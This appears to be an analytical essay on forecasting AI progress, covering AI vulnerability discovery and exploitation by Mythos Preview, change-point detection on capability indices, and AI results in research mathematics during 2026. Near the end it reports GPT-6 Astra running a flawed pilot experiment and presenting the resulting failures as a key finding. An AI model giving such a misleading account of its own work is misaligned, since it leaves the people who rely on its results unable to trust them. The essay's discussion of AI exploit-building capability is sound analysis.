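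Project Glasswing offered up to $100 million of free use, and OpenAI had a similar programme. People who search more code will find more flaws even if their tools stay the same. If the number of flaws found is proportional to the amount of searching, a 3.6-fold increase in searching would explain the whole May figure. If it grows with the square root of the amount of searching, because searchers find the easy flaws first, the increase would have to be about 13-fold. Either seems possible with that much free use, but the partners didn't pay for it in cash, so it's hard to say what the programme really cost. Many organisations were also paying unusual attention to their old code, and some flaws may have gone unnoticed until then only because nobody had looked for them.

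### What earlier models could already do

AISLE tested small or cheap models on the vulnerabilities that Anthropic had used to advertise Mythos Preview. *Small models also found the vulnerabilities* quotes AISLE's main result, that all eight models recognised a flaw in the operating system FreeBSD. One used only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and cost $0.11 per million tokens. Another small model recovered the main reasoning behind a 27-year-old flaw in a different operating system.

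But AISLE had first isolated the relevant code, which is a large part of finding a flaw. Suppose a program has 10,000 sections, one of which has a serious flaw, and a small model always recognises that flaw but also raises a false alarm on 5% of the sound sections. Running it on the whole program would produce one real report and about 500 false ones, or about ten false ones if the false-alarm rate were 0.1%. AISLE's result shows that small models can recognise these flaws when given the right code, but it doesn't show that they could have found them in the whole program at a reasonable cost.

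Other tests used stronger models. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* describes a second attempt to reproduce Anthropic's results, in which Vidoc Security combined GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 with a freely available coding agent. It says that the two attempts undermine the idea that only Mythos Preview could do this, but it doesn't dispute how well the model performed. *Needles and haystacks*, from the security company Semgrep, reports that models given the same prompt consistently did better when ordinary software first picked out suspicious parts of the code than when they received a whole file. This improvement comes from elicitation, since the same model finds more without further training.

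Semgrep's approach also weakens the objection to AISLE's test. If ordinary software can help isolate the relevant code, a small model may not need a person to show it where to look. How much this helps in practice depends on how often the software flags the flawed section and how many sound sections it also flags.

The most discouraging result for Mythos Preview came from curl, a widely used library for transferring data. People had already audited curl's code unusually heavily and run several AI tools on it. Mythos Preview found one low-severity vulnerability and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding problems than the earlier tools. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that AI was already very good at finding vulnerabilities.

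That is plausible, but the result is weaker evidence than it looks, because even a perfect tool would have found almost nothing if curl had almost no flaws left. The case does show that people and older tools had already dealt with most of what Mythos Preview could detect in curl. It can't show how the older tools would have done on less carefully checked code, where most of the extra vulnerabilities probably came from.

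Better exploitation may have increased the number of confirmed vulnerabilities even if discovery hardly improved, because a model that can build a working attack can check whether a suspected flaw is real. Suppose a team has time to review 100 reports a month. If the share of genuine reports rises from one in five to four in five, the team confirms 80 flaws a month instead of 20. That fourfold increase is about as large as the real one, and it could happen even if the new model were no better at noticing suspicious code. Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's main advantages in discovery were fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws were serious.

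It is also easy to credit a model with work that people did. In the first weeks of internal use, some of Anthropic's staff claimed that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions by itself. Anthropic followed up and found that the contributions were real but smaller than they had first seemed, or different in kind. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. AISLE's small models also had human help, since somebody had isolated the code for them.

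### An experiment to separate the explanations

Researchers could separate the effect of a newer model from the effect of a larger budget by giving an older model and a newer one the same code and running each with a small budget and a large one. The hypothetical numbers below show why the actual record isn't enough to separate the two effects.

| Search | Flaws found if money mattered more | Flaws found if the model mattered more |
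|---|---|---|
| Old model, small budget | 10 | 10 |
| Old model, large budget | 30 | 12 |
| New model, small budget | 12 | 30 |
| New model, large budget | 36 | 36 |

The number of flaws rises 3.6-fold from the first row to the last in both columns, as it did at the 21 organisations between 2025 and May 2026. Those organisations moved from the first row to the last almost at once, but only the two middle rows would show why the number rose.

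A fair test would use code that is new to all the models, so that none of them can remember a published flaw. The models should first use the same tools, then the best tools anyone can find for each. If a gap between them closes in the second round, it came from elicitation. They should be compared at equal spending as well as at equal amounts of text processed. GPT-5.5 was four to five times cheaper per token than Mythos Preview, so equal spending would have let it search far more code. Experts who don't know which model wrote which report should then count the real flaws, the false alarms and the hours they spent checking.

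Nobody appears to have published the whole experiment, but several groups have run parts of it. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's researchers gave all the models the same software and the same number of turns. They described Mythos Preview as a clear step beyond earlier leading models. However, they tested exploitation, where the benchmarks already showed a jump, not discovery.

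Anthropic's OSS-Fuzz test comes closer. A model receives an entry point into an open-source program, with no clues about where the flaws are, and must find one and exploit it. According to Epoch AI, Mythos Preview caused at least a crash in 76.7% of attempts, Mythos 5 in 80%, and Opus 4.8 in 61.5%. But in July Anthropic gave Opus 4.8's result as 38.5%. The two figures add up to exactly 100%, so one may be its failure rate, reported by mistake.

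The discrepancy matters because Mythos Preview succeeded about 1.25 times as often as Opus 4.8 by the first figure and twice as often by the second. Both ratios are well below the 3.6-fold rise in recorded vulnerabilities, though success rates and vulnerability counts aren't directly comparable. Opus 4.8 also came out after Mythos Preview, so even a corrected figure wouldn't show what models could do before April. The programs are open source, so the models' training data may have included some of the code or reports of similar flaws.

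The same test gives some of the best evidence that discovery and exploitation are separate skills. Opus 5 found at least a crash in 79.4% of targets, practically the same as Mythos 5, but produced only four complete exploits, while Mythos 5 produced 13. In a test based on known flaws in Firefox, Mythos 5 built a full working exploit in 88% of attempts, Opus 5 in 52% and Opus 4.8 in 9%. A forecaster therefore has good reason to think that exploitation improved sharply with the Mythos models, but much less reason to think that discovery did.

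An outside test from August supports the same conclusion. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* compares many models on the same code, which contained 144 known flaws of a single type. Mythos found 13.9% of the flaws. Kimi K3, an open model, found 24.4% with only slightly more false alarms, and GLM 5.2, another open model, found 16% with slightly fewer. Semgrep sells tools for checking code, tested only one type of flaw, and didn't give each model an equal budget. Still, a model with a large general lead in finding flaws should have done better.

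Anthropic published a small comparison from another field, machine learning. An outside group gave Opus 4.6 and the newer Mythos Preview an unpublished problem whose solution depended on five insights. Mythos Preview rediscovered four and Opus 4.6 rediscovered two. The testers thought an experienced engineer would need between several days and a week to find and test those insights. One problem can't support a general conclusion, but this design tests directly for a new capability, because neither model could have seen the answer and the older model was given the same problem.

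Researchers could still run the security experiment on past code. They could give Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview the 21 organisations' software as it stood in March 2026, then check the models' reports against vulnerabilities recorded later. Neither model could have seen those records in training. The comparison list would need to include flaws that people and other tools had found, because a list of mostly Mythos Preview's own discoveries would favour it. One per cent of Project Glasswing's maximum budget would provide $1 million for the work.

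## Which kind of evidence gives earlier warning

An experiment like that can explain a jump after it has happened, but a forecaster also needs to know how soon she could have seen it coming. Her *lead time* runs from the day she can recognise a sign to the day when acting on it no longer helps. Scores give less lead time when developers keep a model private, or when testers need several results before a change looks like more than chance. New applications give less lead time when nobody thinks to try a use, or when people need months to check that it worked.

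### How soon scores show a faster pace

This delay is hard to measure in real data because nobody knows exactly when AI progress sped up. Ho and colleagues, who developed the method behind the ECI, therefore invented histories of AI in which they chose when progress sped up.

In a typical simulated history, 600 models came out at random dates over ten years. Their ability rose at a steady rate until, say, the start of 2027, and then at a faster steady rate. Each model also fell randomly above or below this trend, typically by 0.05 units, or about a month of progress at the real rate of 0.55 units a year. Thirty benchmarks kept getting harder at the old pace. Each model took a random quarter of them, and the researchers discarded scores outside a range such as 5% to 95%, because ability is hard to judge from scores near 0% or 100%.

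The detector estimated each model's ability from the remaining scores alone. It then fitted a line with one break to the abilities of the leading models, estimating the date of the break as part of the fit. It raised an alarm if the line was sufficiently steeper after the break than before.

When the pace doubled at the start of 2027, the alarm came about three months later. Repeated tests with moderate noise gave delays of two to three months. Noise had the largest effect on the delay. Detection took 4.1 times as long at the highest noise level as at the lowest, which would turn a two-month delay into about eight months. Detection was also slower when only a quarter of the models sped up, which is what outsiders might see if a single company automated its research.

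A three-month delay in detection matters little if the pace only doubles, because AI is then just three months ahead of the old trend. But the detector was hardly any faster when the pace rose eightfold. At that pace, AI would make two years of ordinary progress in the three months before detection.

The alarm also often goes off falsely. In histories with no change of pace, it went off 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the period observed. Even if it never misses a real doubling of the pace, it should raise a forecaster's probability of a doubling from 10% to only 23%, because its Bayes factor is 1/0.38, or about 2.6. Ho and colleagues recommend using the alarm to decide what to investigate, which seems right.

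When run on real scores, the detector put a break in April 2024. The leading models improved by 0.352 units a year before the break and 0.689 after it, which is 1.95 times as fast. Because the threshold was a doubling, the detector had still raised no alarm more than a year after the break, although Epoch AI later compared curves and found strong evidence of acceleration. A lower threshold would have caught the change but also caused more false alarms.

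### Why the real delay is longer

The simulation assumes a steady supply of benchmarks of suitable difficulty, but real benchmarks become too easy as models improve. The best FrontierMath score rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% in September 2026. On the logistic curve that Ho and colleagues use, another capability gain of the same size would raise the score only to 99.7%. Mistakes in a benchmark's questions can easily hide a difference that small.

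A new, harder benchmark doesn't immediately solve the problem, because researchers can't tell how hard it is when nearly every model scores close to zero. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks.

Estimates of a model's ability also change when Epoch AI adds data. Lee gives Claude Fable 5.1 an ECI of 164 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, while Mantell and Stewart (2026) give it 166 in *The Epoch Brief*. Epoch AI found that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year. If that pace doubled, the best score would gain only 3.5 extra points in three months, and a two-point revision is more than half of that.

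The simulation tests every model as soon as it exists, but outsiders usually have to wait for a model's release, which adds a further delay. If a developer keeps a model private for four months, outsiders using the same detector would get the alarm seven months after the pace changed. If the pace had increased eightfold, AI would by then have made more than four and a half years of progress at the earlier pace. The developer's own staff could know much sooner if they run the tests and look at the results.

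New applications can give earlier warning than performance jumps, because a company can publish what a model has done long before it releases the model. OpenAI did this several times with mathematics in 2026.

### Research mathematics in 2026

In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years ago, many of his colleagues would have said the time to panic was when AI solved major mathematical problems. They even mentioned the Millennium Prize Problems, seven problems with a $1 million prize each.

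At the start of the year, AI's benchmark scores were more impressive than its research results. The 40% score on FrontierMath had already exceeded Todd's forecast for the end of 2026. Someone who looked only at the scores should have expected more fast progress, but couldn't have known what that progress would mean for research, because the benchmark's problems have known answers.

Someone who read only the results had less reason to expect large gains. AI had solved some open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) recalls in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that people wondered whether anyone had tried those problems before, or whether a similar solution was already in print. In March, the host of an OpenAI forum asked whether it was fair to call AI "occasionally helpful" to mathematicians. An Epoch AI interview with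 the mathematician Daniel Litt, from before that year's major results, treated it as an open question whether AI could ever solve a Millennium problem.

In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can lie one unit apart. The Decoder reported that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. Anyone following AI results should then have expected more, but they didn't know how many problems OpenAI had tried. One success in ten attempts would be much stronger evidence than one in 10,000. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, the mathematician Terence Tao discussed this selection bias in reported AI discoveries.

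FrontierMath scores may have been an equally strong warning by mid-May. If performance improved evenly on the logistic scale between December and September, the best score was about 78% at that point. But with only two dated scores, we can't tell whether most of the rise came before or after May.

By July, someone had used Anthropic's model Fable to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions. The conjecture says, roughly, that if a transformation built from polynomials passes a simple test for being reversible near each point, then other polynomials can reverse it everywhere. Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) that the example was extremely quick to verify but that a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find it. Models from two companies had now settled famous questions in two branches of mathematics.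 Anyone following these results should have expected models to refute more conjectures by finding counterexamples, but had little reason yet to expect long proofs.

Some people were already looking further ahead. In June, the Dwarkesh Podcast discussed whether people would understand an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. In August, Litt attended a summit at OpenAI on the future of mathematics. According to *The End of Mathematics* (Litt, 2026), participants started from the premise that AI would become robustly superhuman at mathematics. They had agreed not to debate this premise, so it was an assumption, not a forecast, and it had no date.

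In September, Tristan Buckmaster announced that he and Levent Alpöge had found a flow, driven by an outside force, that breaks down in finite time under the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction. The next day, according to *Happy, those able to know the causes of things* (Guillen, 2026), OpenAI announced that an internal model had found a similar breakdown for the Navier–Stokes equations, which include friction. Patel counts this as a solved Millennium problem and says it took 88 hours.

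The scores from that time gave little indication of what would follow. Models were close to the maximum score on FrontierMath. Lee reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170 on Epoch AI's mathematics index and 166 on its general index. If points on the two indices are comparable, the model's mathematical ability was three or four months ahead of its general ability. From these scores, one could reasonably have expected AI to do somewhat better in mathematics than in other fields.

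On 6 October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. OpenAI withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. The success rate was therefore roughly 9%, counting partial progress, and knowing the total largely answers the worry about selective reporting. Someone tracking results could now expect a somewhat better model to solve many more problems from the same list.

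Proofs of the most famous problems followed in November. *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* (Linford, 2026) reports that physicists appointed by OpenAI affirmed the computer-checked version of its AI's proof of the Yang–Mills problem, a Millennium problem from particle physics. Claude and Alpöge then proved the Riemann hypothesis. *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic used Claude to cut the computer-checkable version from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. On 23 November, Anthropic released a proof of a problem that computer scientists had treated since the late 1970s as a warm-up for P versus NP (Herbst's *167 Years, Then a Week* (2026) gives the date). Within four months, it was clear that the summer's counterexamples were not the limit of what AI could do.

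FrontierMath therefore gave the earlier warning. Its score was well above expectations about nine months before October's manuscripts, while the first major research result came five months before them. But the research results were much easier to interpret, because after May nobody had to guess which FrontierMath score was high enough for research. A model had already done it. Neither kind of evidence could have led a forecaster to expect the Riemann hypothesis in November.

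OpenAI's list of problems could become a better indicator than either performance jumps or unexpected applications. A neutral group could give each new model the unsolved problems from the list, with the same prompts and budget, and publish a success rate every few months. This would directly measure a real use of AI, and unlike FrontierMath, the list would still have thousands of hard problems left. But the group would need access to unreleased models, or its results would again be months behind.

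### How forecasters changed their minds

Earlier in 2026, Patel would probably have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. On 13 November he wrote that AI systems as good as the best human AI researchers were a couple of years away, and possibly a couple of months. He now expected AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030.

The speed of progress in mathematics was a major reason Patel changed his views. He describes models that couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, could barely solve any high-school contest problems in 2024 and won olympiad gold in 2025, a year before the Navier–Stokes result. He says his views changed over the previous three months, so they began to change well after the unit distance result. Although he follows the subject professionally, that first striking result was not enough to persuade him.

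Patel also used measures from inside the companies. METR spent three months at Anthropic and concluded that the company's progress on well-scoped tasks was twice as fast as a year before, mostly because of AI. Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. The OpenAI researchers who used AI most used about $1,000 of coding agents a day at the start of the summer and over $7,000 a day by the end of August.

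These figures measure something closer to the gain forecasters fear than any public benchmark does, and they may rise earlier. Claude's share of the work rose at least 26-fold in six months, while Anthropic's own capability index was still rising at about its old rate in September. But spending on agents and leading a piece of work are inputs to research, so the figures would be much better evidence of a coming jump if a company also published how many useful discoveries resulted.

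In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation is 2040.

Erdil mainly doubts that there will be a *software-only singularity*, in which computing power and real-world data stay roughly fixed but AI systems keep finding better ways to use them, and so get better at finding further improvements. This continues long enough to fit, say, ten years of progress into six months. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to give this more than a 10–20% chance over the next three years. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, puts it above 50%.

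Two independent observations, each with a Bayes factor of 2, would move Erdil from 20% to 50%, since that is only a fourfold increase in odds. The mathematical results probably aren't such observations. They show that AI can do difficult research, but not how much faster research would go with a fixed number of chips, so Erdil can accept all of them without changing his mind.

Measuring progress at fixed computing power would address his doubt more directly. Ho and colleagues estimate that better methods reduce the computing needed to reach a given ability about sixfold a year, which would raise ability by about 0.3 units a year with no extra computing. However, their estimates range from no change to a 50-fold reduction a year, depending on the family of models. Given this uncertainty, a software-only speed-up could be well under way before anyone could detect it this way.

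### Whether mathematics is a special case

AI's scores and results in mathematics may both be poor guides to how it will do in other work, because mathematics is unusually easy to check. A computer can verify a formal proof, which lets developers train models on millions of attempts without a person marking them. It can also check a counterexample quickly. Patel acknowledges that progress has been greatest in the parts of mathematics where computers can do this checking. He quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up profound new fields.

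Patel replies that this matters less in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians want understanding, so a new concept can be worth more to them than the answer to a conjecture. AI companies mostly want a method that makes training cheaper or models better, and they can test whether it works. According to Patel, the AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks people could have invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, two years earlier. If other such advances only require combining existing ideas, persistent systems with broad knowledge could find many of them.

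This is a good reply for ideas that researchers can test in small experiments. It is weaker for ideas whose benefits only appear in a very large training run, because testing them may cost many millions of dollars. Researchers also have to notice when an experiment has measured the wrong thing.

Epoch AI has tested that kind of judgment on its own work. In February 2026, one of its researchers tried to automate his job with AI, which failed every task. The group later gave six models 11 tasks, including planning research, designing graphics and writing short articles, and marked the work by the standards it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back every piece of work.

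One failure bears on Patel's argument. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but allowed them too little text, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It presented those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. An automatic checker would have confirmed that the experiment ran. A system that makes this mistake could run thousands of experiments a day and still mislead people who rely on the results.

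In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Hong reported that none of six recent models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two roughly tied on the ECI. The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended ones. In research tasks, they reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. These results are strong evidence that neither a high ECI score nor a run of famous proofs shows that AI can replace a researcher. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel similarly says it is naive to expect a system like GPT-6 to automate all white-collar work, because current models lack basic learning abilities.

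But work that is hard to check has also improved quickly. On the Remote Labor Index, where people judge the finished work, the best system completed 2.5% of projects in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Fable 5 later reached 15.8%. Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% in November 2026. Better supporting software accounts for part of the rise, but a roughly 16-fold increase in about a year on work judged by people makes it unlikely that progress depends entirely on automatic checking. Mathematics looks more like an early case than an isolated one, though it doesn't show how long other fields will take to follow.

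Epoch AI's marking scheme could give some warning of when models will become reliable enough to finish whole tasks unaided. As with the surveyors' 100-step job, the share of requirements a model meets should rise well before it can do so. If a task has ten independent requirements, a model that meets 65% of them on average would finish it 1% of the time, and one that meets 82% would finish it 14% of the time. Fable 5.1 is already reliable enough at one task, a basic chart-making exercise. Epoch AI removed it from the test because the model usually got it right at the first try, and Epoch AI's staff now partly automate that step.
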